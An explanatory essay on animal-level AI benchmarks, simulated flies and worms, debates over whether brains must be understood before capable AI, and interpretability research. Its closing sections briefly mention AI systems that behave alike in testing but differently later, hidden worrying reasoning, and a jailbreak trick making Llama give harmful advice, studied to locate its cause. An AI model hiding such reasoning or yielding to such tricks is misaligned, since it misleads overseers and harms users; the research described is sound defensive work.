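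In a 2019 competition, entrants had to train their agents without seeing the tasks. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) calls the results disappointing. *The Animal-AI Environment*, as published in 2025, compares the two best entrants with newer agents and with 59 children aged 6 to 10, who played 40 of the tasks.

| Agent | How it works | Place among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Trrrrr | Reinforcement learning, 70 million training steps | 1st |
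| ironbar | Reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | 2nd |
| Dreamer-v3 | Learns a model of its surroundings, 25 million steps | would have been 25th |
| Hand-written rules | Heads for food it detects; turns when stuck | would have been 27th |
| Random actions | None | would have been 60th |
| Standard PPO | A common reinforcement-learning method, 25 million steps | would have been 61st |

The children did better overall than the two winners, although the winners were better at fetching food and about as good at choosing between rewards. A short set of hand-written rules ranked within two places of Dreamer-v3, even though Dreamer-v3 had practised on one variant of every task. This suggests that an agent can rank respectably with little of the reasoning that the harder levels are meant to measure. Three levels, including those on hidden objects and cause and effect, were hard for the children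 and for every agent.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model tried every task three times. At each turn, it received a picture of the arena and wrote a short script that set how far the agent moved or turned. The models passed some of the tasks in the first two levels but very few of the later ones. They did not beat the ten best competition entrants on any level, and the children did clearly better than the models. Showing the models a worked example made no notable difference on the first three levels.

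These models date from mid-2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what language models can do in late 2026. They were also at a disadvantage to the children because they could write at most 30 scripts per task and saw nothing while a script was running. An agent that turned around could therefore miss a ball that was in view only halfway through the turn.

These comparisons are with children, so they can't show whether any system is at the level of an insect. A bee might do worse than the hand-written rules at string-pulling but far better at finding its way home.

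### Virtual flies that learn by imitation

*Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, describes virtual rats, mice and flies that several groups have trained to imitate real animals. Researchers film the animals, then train a network to move a simulated body, rewarding it for closely matching the filmed movements.

*Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most detailed simulated animal bodies. The team took apart real flies, imaged the pieces under a microscope, and assembled a simulated body with 67 parts and 102 degrees of freedom. The simulation estimates the forces of air on the wings and lets the feet stick to surfaces. Two artificial neural networks, neither of which uses the fly's connectome, control the body, one for flying and one for walking.

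| | Flying | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 216 flights, about 43 seconds in total | about 13,000 clips, about 64 minutes |
| Data kept for testing | 56 flights | 3,200 clips |
| Median error in position | 0.25 mm | 0.4 cm as printed |
| Median error in body orientation | less than 5° | 4° |
| A difference from real flies | Wingbeat frequency changes by up to about 10 Hz in manoeuvres, compared with up to 40 Hz | Front legs adjust their stride more in left turns than in right turns |

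The flight error is less than a tenth of the model's body length, which is impressive after 43 seconds of training data. But the researchers gave the flight network a basic wingbeat, so it only had to learn small adjustments. The flights came from *Drosophila hydei*, a larger relative of the species whose body they modelled. The printed walking error may be a misprint for 0.4 mm, because it is longer than the fly's 0.297 cm body, yet Vaxenburg and his co-authors describe the tracking as accurate.

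These errors measure how closely the virtual fly follows a path that a real fly chose. At every step, the network receives the desired change in position and orientation and computes how to move the wings or legs. In two further experiments, a second network used images from simulated eyes to steer the fly over bumps and through a winding trench. The researchers reused the flight network without retraining it. Even in these experiments, they specified the fly's target speed and height.

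Many of a fly's behaviours remain untested in this model. The researchers used 392 annotated video frames to show that its legs can reach grooming positions, but didn't train it to groom. They made its mouth sticky so that others could model feeding and courtship. The flight network can't move the legs and the walking network can't move the wings, so neither network can make the model take off or land.

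Calling the model "indistinguishable" from a real fly means little unless the situations and the length of the test are specified. A judge who watched it walk for a few seconds might well mistake its movements for a real fly's, but over an hour would notice that it never stopped to eat, clean itself or fly away.

### What a nematode benchmark would need

The worm is useful for making these choices explicit because biologists have measured so much of its behaviour. The benchmark below is an illustration, not a published proposal, and its reversal counts are made up.

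The test would need a standard simulated body, so that entrants compete only on their controllers. The body should lie on simulated agar and have a worm's muscles and senses. It should detect odours only at the tip of its nose, so that no entrant can steer by comparing odours at the two ends of the body.

The benchmark would also need a set of situations that bring out different parts of the worm's repertoire:

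| Situation | What to measure | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Bare agar | Speed, reversals, sharp turns, and the four numbers that describe posture | Unnatural movement |
| A patch of attractive odour | Time to arrive, and how many worms leave again | A controller that simply stops at the source |
| Repeated taps on the dish | Distance backed up after each tap | Failure to habituate |
| A salt gradient, after feeding or starving | Direction of travel | Lack of memory |
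| An hour on food | Length of roaming and dwelling states | Drift over time |
| A combination kept secret, such as a tap during a climb up a gradient | All of the above | Memorised responses |

Finally, it would need a score that allows for the natural differences between real worms:

score = average squared difference between a simulated and a real worm / average squared difference between two real worms

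Suppose the measurement is the number of reversals in ten minutes. Real worms average w with variance v, and simulated worms average m with variance u. If the animals behave independently, the score is

((m − w)² + u + v) / 2v

If real worms average 10 reversals with a variance of 4, four models would score as follows:

| Model | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches real worms | 10 | 4 | 1.0 |
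| Reverses too often | 15 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Always reverses exactly 10 times | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always reverses exactly 12 times | 12 | 0 | 1.0 |

A low score isn't always good. The third model scores as more worm-like than a real worm because the average animal is closer to most worms than they are to one another. The fourth gets a perfect 1.0 although it has the wrong average and no variation. The benchmark should therefore also divide the variance of the simulated worms by that of the real ones. A model that gets 1 on both measures must have the right average and spread.

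The choice of real worms also affects the score. If the organisers mixed worms of different ages or raised them at different temperatures, the variance might rise from 4 to 16. The model that reverses 15 times would then score 1.4 instead of 4.1 without having improved. All the worms should be of the same age and sex and raised in the same conditions, and the simulated worm should represent that group.

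Averaging the scores across situations would also be a mistake. A model that scored 1 in nine situations and 11 when someone tapped the dish would average 2, the same as a model that was slightly wrong in all ten. Publishing each score separately would show the difference. BAAIWorm, for example, might do reasonably well on its zigzag toward food but would fail the tap test because it can't reverse.

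### Objections

One objection is that a test based on a single animal is narrow. Some worm-like tasks are also easy. *Towards the Neuroevolution of Low-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Pontes-Filho, Olsen and colleagues, 2022) argues that the search for general AI should start with the learning abilities of very simple animals. In one of its tasks, an agent with a single light sensor learns by taste whether black or white food is edible, and has to learn again when the edible color changes. Quite small networks solved this task, but they couldn't do most of what a worm does.

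Zador and colleagues reply that almost all animals share the same core physical skills, so progress on one species should help with others. The virtual fly only modestly supports this. Its flight network handled new visual tasks, but walking in the same body required a separate network and about ten times as many training steps. Transfer between species is likely to be harder.

Better scoring could make the results more general. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance on a particular test from the underlying capability. A score of 80% on a set of mazes means little unless we know how hard the mazes are, but the size of the largest maze a system reliably solves helps predict how it will do on other mazes. A worm benchmark could report the weakest gradient a model can climb and compare it with the weakest that real worms can climb.

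Another objection is that a system could pass by imitation. George (2017) argues in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* that enough data and computation can "solve" almost any narrowly defined task. His example is a network that played the video game Breakout at a supposedly human level but did much worse when the screen's brightness changed. He would reserve "human-level" for tests that require learning from few examples, coping with conditions unlike the training data, and taking on new tasks. The same rule would make sense for "nematode-level".

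Zador and his co-authors partly accept the concern. They write that the success of language models in conversation shows how easily people attribute intelligence to a machine, and that a judge watching an artificial worm could make the same mistake. They respond by treating flexible behaviour as central to what animals do and suggesting that researchers can tailor the tests to generalisation and lifelong memory. The secret situations in the worm benchmark do this. A model that handled them after training on films of worms would deserve to pass a test of behaviour. But it might still work nothing like a worm, just as the digital sphinx walks like a fly but has a worm's wiring.

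The last objection is that failing an animal test is weak evidence about an AI's ability in language or mathematics. In 2022, Zador and colleagues expected language models to keep struggling with physical common sense because they had no experience of the real world. The arena results from 2024 fit this expectation, but the test format could also explain them. Burden notes that a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read. Likewise, a language model may miss a ball because it has to steer by writing scripts, even if it understands where the ball is.

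The proponents' main reply is that the value of such tests depends on what people want a machine to do. They answer the common remark that engineers don't study birds to build better planes by pointing out that planes were never supposed to match birds. Someone who wanted a machine to fly through dense foliage and land gently on a branch should study birds closely. By the same reasoning, the designers of a robot that must look after itself in a forest could learn a lot from a worm test, though a system that only has to prove theorems doesn't need to pass one.

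## Whether understanding must come before capable AI

A system that only has to prove theorems may never need to behave like a worm, but its designers might still need to understand simple nervous systems before they can build it. People make three separate claims about this:

- Engineers have to copy brains to build capable AI.
- The failure to simulate a worm shows that human-level AI is far off.
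- People shouldn't rely on powerful AI systems until they understand how they work.

Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. Someone could think, for example, that engineers can build powerful AI without understanding it, and that this is why nobody should rely on it.

### Copying brains

Hardly anyone defends the strict version of the claim about copying. In *Worm-level Control through Search-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lechner, Grosu and Hasani (2017) make a typical weaker claim, that evolution had given nervous systems "near-optimal structures" for producing behaviour. They took the circuit that makes a worm back away from a tap and trained its connection strengths to balance a pole, a standard problem in control engineering. The circuit did as well as existing methods. This shows that a worm's circuit can be useful, but engineers could already solve the problem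 without one.

Copying a biological network's wiring may not be enough by itself. *Reinforcement learning in densely recurrent biological networks* (2025) reports that a biological network performed much better at its tasks after training.

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, comes closest to the strict version. Byrnes expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, but thinks a different kind of AI will, using a learning algorithm like that of the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain. He expects engineers to copy or reinvent only the algorithm, not the spiking neurons, so in his view even the most brain-like AI doesn't require emulating any animal. He hopes engineers won't succeed until there is a much better plan for making such AI safe.

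### The argument from the unsimulated worm

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, use the worm as evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI). By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The worm has only 302 neurons, researchers have mapped their connections, and computers are powerful enough to simulate them.
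2. Researchers also have large datasets that record everything a worm senses and what it does next.
3. After a decade of work, nobody can get a simulated worm to crawl or eat.
4. So what's missing is an algorithm.
5. If engineers can't find the algorithm for one of the smallest brains, they may not find the algorithms for transformative AGI by 2043 either.

They leave the last step implicit and say they don't expect AGI to come from simulating brains. They use the worm, along with walking robots, self-driving cars and radiology, to argue that progress is less certain than it looks. They still give a 60% chance that someone will invent the necessary algorithms in time.

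The worm therefore has only a limited effect on their conclusion. They get 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten events, each conditional on the earlier ones. If the algorithms were certain to be developed, the result would rise only to about 0.7% (0.4 / 0.6). The lowest of the ten probabilities is the 16% chance that running such a system will cost less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work, and even a perfect simulation of the worm would do little to change that chance.

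Claire Evans (2025), a journalist who wrote about OpenWorm for WIRED, draws a stronger conclusion in her newsletter:

1. The worm is one of the most thoroughly studied animals, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for decades.
2. Every neuroscientist she spoke to despaired of ever having a working model of how its neurons drive its behaviour.
3. AGI would be at least as hard to build as an artificial worm.
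4. So nobody needs to worry about AGI arriving soon.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which Evans doesn't state and, later in the same piece, gives a reason to doubt. She distinguishes biologists, who judge a model by how well it helps them understand a living thing, from engineers, who borrow whatever is useful from nature. She describes AI models as simplified abstractions that don't mirror the brain. If engineers can build useful systems this way, they don't need to build an artificial worm first.

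### Can simulated worms crawl?

The statement that simulated worms can't crawl was wrong in 2023. Niebur and Erdős simulated a creeping worm in 1991, and Boyle and colleagues' model could crawl and swim. Evans herself describes a mechanical model of a worm inching forward, although each second of movement takes ten hours to compute.

The part about eating is better supported, since even BAAIWorm, which came out the year after the essay, only moves toward food. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could more safely have written that no simulation produces the worm's full range of behaviour from its measured nervous system, which was true then and is still true.

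Their description also overstates how complete the data is. Researchers can film a worm while they change the smell or temperature around it, but they don't record everything it senses. No public dataset covers even 90% of a worm's neurons. The overconfident forecasts cited as evidence of the field's optimism came from Dalrymple, who worked on Nemaload, not OpenWorm.

### A missing algorithm or missing data

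These corrections matter because the argument depends on why the simulations fall short. If researchers had all the relevant data and still failed, a missing algorithm would be a reasonable explanation. But nobody has measured the strengths of most of the worm's connections, so researchers have to guess thousands of them, and failing to guess correctly doesn't show that they lack an algorithm for intelligence.

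Evans's own figures suggest that a lack of data is holding back worm simulation. She reports that a complete molecular-scale simulation could need up to 200,000 experiments on real worms, at least ten more years and tens of millions of dollars. Haspel and colleagues also blamed a lack of data for OpenWorm's slow progress, and their plan calls for recordings from 90,000 worms.

*On collective behavior in C. elegans* (2025) describes a study in which researchers trained three standard types of recurrent network to imitate the worm's whole connectome. The training data came from c302, OpenWorm's system for building networks, which can generate as much data as needed. The best network imitated the simulated nervous system's responses to a wide range of stimuli, so an ordinary learning algorithm could handle a network of this size when it had enough examples. But it learned to imitate c302, including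 all the provisional values that OpenWorm never replaced.

An algorithm is missing in the sense that nobody knows all the rules by which a worm's connections change as it learns, and no amount of wiring data will reveal them directly. But engineers don't need the worm's rules to build a machine that learns, because they have had other effective learning rules for decades.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes answered this kind of argument before either essay appeared. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that explaining how a brain does something is much harder than building a machine that does the same useful thing.

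He starts with evidence that simple parts can work together in ways that nobody can explain. In 1996, Adrian Thompson described a circuit he had designed by artificial evolution, which did something seemingly impossible with only 37 logic gates. The circuit behaved differently on supposedly identical chips and seemed to rely on electrical effects that a human designer would try to avoid. Even more odd effects could evolve in neurons, because they have chemical and mechanical properties as well as electrical ones.

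Byrnes's main biological example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons in crabs and lobsters. Biologists have studied it for decades and know how its neurons are connected, but still can't fully explain how the circuit works. He takes this example from *The Idea of the Brain*, a history of neuroscience, and says he hadn't checked its references. He thinks that if the account is right, a complete explanation of even the simplest worm's nervous system is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

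But the ganglion's job is simple: it produces a rhythm. An engineer who needs a rhythm that repeats every two seconds can write

output = sin(πt)

where t is the time in seconds. This does the useful part of the job without any of the biology. Byrnes argues that the same should be true of any useful circuit in the brain. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so there should be an understandable account of what a circuit achieves and why it helps. People can then write their own program to achieve it.

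He is most confident about the cortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns, making predictions and choosing actions. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks contain the instincts. An instinct might help in 500 common situations and do harm in 499 others. Evolution would keep it because it helps slightly more often than it hurts, but no simple account would explain what it is for.

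This leads to his strangest claim, that the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. He added a paragraph to clarify that he holds the two to different standards. For humans, he means understanding a known set of abilities, such as holding conversations and inventing technology, while for the worm he means understanding every way its nervous system helps it survive and reproduce, including responses that matter only once in several generations. He accepts that a human nervous system is vastly more complex, and that explaining one worm behaviour is feasible.

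The claim is less surprising once the standards are clear, but it is still a reply to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Worm researchers usually aim for the demanding standard and AI engineers for the easier one, so failure to meet the demanding standard is weak evidence about whether the easier one can be met.

The rhythm example also shows how Byrnes's argument could fail. A real worm can stop at any point in its crawling cycle and set off again in either direction, which a sine wave can't reproduce. If the stopping and restarting matter, an engineer who uses a sine wave has left out something useful. The argument works only if people can tell which parts of a circuit's behaviour are worth copying.

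### A simple rule can produce a complicated system

Machine learning shows how something simple can produce something that is hard to explain. Gradient descent, which sets the connection strengths in most artificial networks, repeats this step for every connection:

new w = w − η × (rate at which the error changes with w)

Here w is the strength of the connection and η is a small number that controls the size of each step. Suppose a network has one connection that multiplies its input by w, and the correct output for an input of 2 is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. With η at 0.05, the first step changes w to 1.8, the next changes it to 2.28, and later steps bring it closer to 3.

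The rule contains nothing about the number 3 or what the network is for. The same rule can train a network to steer a car or write poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare training with evolution, whose simple principles produce extremely intricate results. Engineers can therefore understand a training method completely and still know very little about the system it produces.

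### Did evolution supply more than an algorithm?

The human brain may be a poor example of a simple learning algorithm, because evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years. Zador's examples of innate ability, such as burrow-building in deer mice, show that animals have a lot of useful structure before they learn anything.

Byrnes replies that the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome. Zador's figures show that the genome is too small to hold a separate instruction for every connection, but that doesn't show that the instructions are simple. At 8 bits a character, the human genome has room for about 750 million characters of text, or a program of 15 million lines with 50 characters each. Even if only 1% of the genome shaped how the brain learns, there would be room for 150,000 lines.

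He also points out that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no clear connection to life on the savannah. This is better evidence for a general learning ability. But the change started from an ape's brain, so it may have been a small addition to something already very complicated. A commenter on Byrnes's earlier essay similarly suggested that the intelligence rats already have might be the hard part, because it includes a long list of finely tuned survival behaviours, while whatever humans added might be easier to understand and build.

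In his reply, Byrnes accepts part of the objection. He thinks the cortex does much the same calculation in rats and humans, but human intelligence needs a lot of cortex, with suitable connections between its regions. The cortex also needs signals from other parts of the brain to guide what it learns, such as signals that mark human speech as important. So the algorithm would need some help from evolution. Byrnes doesn't think engineers have to reproduce human social instincts to build AGI, but he thinks understanding them would help make it safe.

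Engineers can sometimes use more training in place of what evolution provided. The worm-based controller by Bhattasali and colleagues could swim before any training, while an ordinary network needed much more experience to do about as well. In that task, innate structure reduced the training needed but wasn't necessary. Language models use a simple learning rule, but they get help from complex data, since they learn from text written by people with human brains and thousands of years of culture behind them.

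The objection therefore weakens Byrnes's claim that the core of intelligence is simple, but it does much less to support the argument from the worm. Even if engineers have to replace a great deal that evolution supplied, they may not have to find the replacement by studying a worm.

### What AI systems have done without a simulated worm

AI has progressed quickly on hard reasoning problems while the worm remains unsimulated, which suggests that the lack of a simulation isn't a reliable sign that AI is missing something basic. One of the hardest tests of this kind is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and it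 later solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. The scores aren't directly comparable because Epoch had changed the problems, but corrections alone can't explain such a large rise.

ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to learning, because a system has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. People can solve all of these environments. The best of the leading AI models scored 0.5% around the time of the benchmark's release in March, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory of the task. The 62.7% score is the fairer one for comparing models. The foundation says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

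These results show that engineers don't have to simulate a worm before AI can reason at a high level. They don't refute Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast, which also requires cheap, capable robots, or confirm Byrnes's account of intelligence. Byrnes thinks language models lack the core of intelligence, and he proposes a different test, in which an AI starts a company and builds it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

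The sceptics have a better case in robotics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that an ant has about 250,000 neurons and can walk over rough ground soon after it emerges as an adult. They contrast this with football-playing robots from 2023 that trained extensively in simulation and still often tripped on flat surfaces. Robots have improved since then, but AntBot and the Delft drones each reproduce only a small part of what an insect does.

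AI systems also struggle to learn from little experience. Byrnes notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours. Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan (2024) report in *Discovering neural policies to drive behaviour by integrating deep reinforcement learning agents* that reinforcement-learning systems can need thousands of hours of play to get good at an Atari game. These weaknesses are evidence about how much work remains. The failure to simulate the worm adds little to that evidence, because researchers would probably have failed whether human-level AI was near or far.

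### Steering a living worm

Li and her two co-authors wanted to find out whether an artificial agent could learn to guide a living worm. They couldn't collect thousands of hours of data from a live animal, and they couldn't train the agent in simulation because no adequate simulation of the worm existed.

The researchers used optogenetics on six genetic lines of worm, which differed in which neurons responded to light and in whether light activated or silenced them. Each worm crawled in an arena 4 cm wide, under a camera that took three pictures a second. The agent received six numbers from each picture, describing the worm's position and the angles of its head and body. It used the numbers from the last 15 pictures, 90 in total. It could only turn the light on or off, and it earned a reward when the worm got closer to a target.

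For each line, the researchers recorded five hours of worms crawling while a light flashed at random. To get more out of these recordings, they randomly moved and rotated the worms' paths during training. They trained 20 or 30 agents separately on the same data and averaged their decisions, because single agents were unreliable. The agents had no model of the worm's circuits and no information about which neurons the light affected.

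| Neurons affected by the light | Closer to the target than worms without the agent? | Reached food past obstacles with the agent | Reached it without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIY, activated | Yes | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| One AWC neuron, activated | Yes | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Several types, silenced | Yes | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All neurons, silenced | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| IL1 and PQR, activated | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
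| Motor neurons in the ventral cord, activated | No | Not tested | Not tested |

In the five successful lines, the worms also got closer to the target than worms under randomly flashing light. With AIY, the agents did as well as a method designed by human experts. The agents found different strategies for different neurons. For example, when light silenced the whole nervous system, they used the burst of movement that followed each freeze.

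The worms did much of the task themselves. The agents had no information about the obstacles, which were small pieces of paper, and the worms had to find their own way around them. When the researchers put the agents' target half a centimetre from the food, eight of ten worms in each of the two best lines left the target and reached the food. Harvard MCB's *AI Agents Help Worms Find Food by Integrating with Their Nervous Systems* describes this as the animals overriding the agents' signals.

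The experiment shows that a machine can learn to control part of a nervous system without a model of how it works. But the experiment still depended on biological knowledge. Earlier biologists had worked out how to put light-sensitive proteins into chosen neurons, and the researchers gave the agents measurements that they already knew were important for worm navigation. The task was also much easier than simulating a worm, because a real worm supplied everything except the timing of the light.

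The researchers learned something about how the neurons affect movement from agents that had already learned to use them. They mapped the head and body angles at which each set of agents turned on the light. Sets with similar maps could steer each other's worms fairly well, but agents trained on AIY worms tended to drive AWC worms away from the target.

Li's team is now exploring whether the method could adjust electrical brain stimulation for people with Parkinson's disease, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Make ‘Cyborg Worms’ with a Brain Guided by AI*. A controller that nobody fully understands is harmless when it steers a worm around a dish, but people would want to know much more about when it might fail before using it in a patient's brain.

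### Relying on systems that nobody understands

People who say understanding should come before reliance are concerned that even developers do not understand their AI systems. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted by velocityeleven in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*). He called this nearly unprecedented in the history of technology and said that people were right to be concerned. Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, write that this lack of understanding becomes less acceptable as models grow more capable and more widely used. They want to understand the models partly to judge whether the models are fit for their purpose.

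None of them says people should stop using language models until someone fully explains them. Anthropic sells its Claude models while it studies them, so in practice it acts on a weaker version of the claim, that people need to understand models better as the stakes rise.

A language model should be far easier to study than a worm, because researchers have almost everything that Haspel and colleagues want to measure in the animal:

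| | Worm | Language model, for its developers |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Mapped, but different in each animal | Known exactly and identical in every copy |
| Connection strengths | Mostly unknown | Every weight known |
| Activity | About half the nervous system in the best recordings | All of it, as often as needed |
| Changing one part | Difficult, with variable results | Exact and repeatable |
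| How it came to be | Evolution, with few records | Training that developers can record |

Yet developers still can't explain most of what these models do. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg compares building one to growing a tomato plant, which you can water and weed without knowing how it works. As with the simulated microprocessor, access to every part doesn't guarantee an explanation, so complete measurements of the worm may not be enough to explain it. Researchers still lack many of the worm's numbers, whereas they have all of the language model's numbers but can't say what most of them are for.

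### How much circuit tracing explains

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in 2024, with a method called circuit tracing. A single artificial neuron is hard to interpret because it often takes part in many unrelated tasks. So they trained a replacement for part of the model, using 30 million "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas or rhyming words. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

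In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, the model appeared to identify the state as Texas first and then combine "Texas" with "capital" to get Austin. The researchers tested this on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating the ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the intermediate step helps cause the answer, although the model also used a shortcut that went more directly from Dallas to Austin.

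The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement also copies the original imperfectly, and it doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from several organisations have since repeated and extended the work.

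Later results can look much more complete. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to sort features into groups, which people had previously done by hand. Their method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. This figure measures how often the method finds one expected step in a task that researchers already understood, not how much of the model's behavior they can explain.

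An explanation of one task may also be of little use for understanding another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures how well a small part of a model, called a circuit, performs a task compared with the whole model, where 1 means about equally well. In a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, a circuit found on arithmetic scored 0.92 on arithmetic but 0.04 on a task that involves working out which person in a sentence receives something. The fly models have a similar limit, since success with the feeding circuit doesn't show that they model the rest of the brain correctly.

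### How much understanding is enough

People already rely on many things they can't explain, including guide dogs and other people, because they have long experience with how these behave. The same approach can work for AI when it is used in conditions close to those it was tested in and its mistakes do little harm.

Behavioral testing works less well when a system may meet situations that nobody has tested. Two AI systems could give the same answers throughout testing and behave differently later, like the two simulated worms that crawl identically until something disturbs them. Looking inside the systems might reveal the difference earlier. Lindsey and colleagues report that their methods can sometimes uncover worrying reasoning that isn't clear from a model's answers, but a method that works on a quarter of prompts can't rule it out.

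Complete understanding is probably unrealistic, and it may not be necessary. An engineer who wants to know why a model gives harmful advice needs to find only the parts responsible for that behaviour. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took this narrower approach to a trick that gets a version of Llama to give harmful advice. Its automated system found groups of features responsible for the behaviour, which researchers could adjust to change what the model did.
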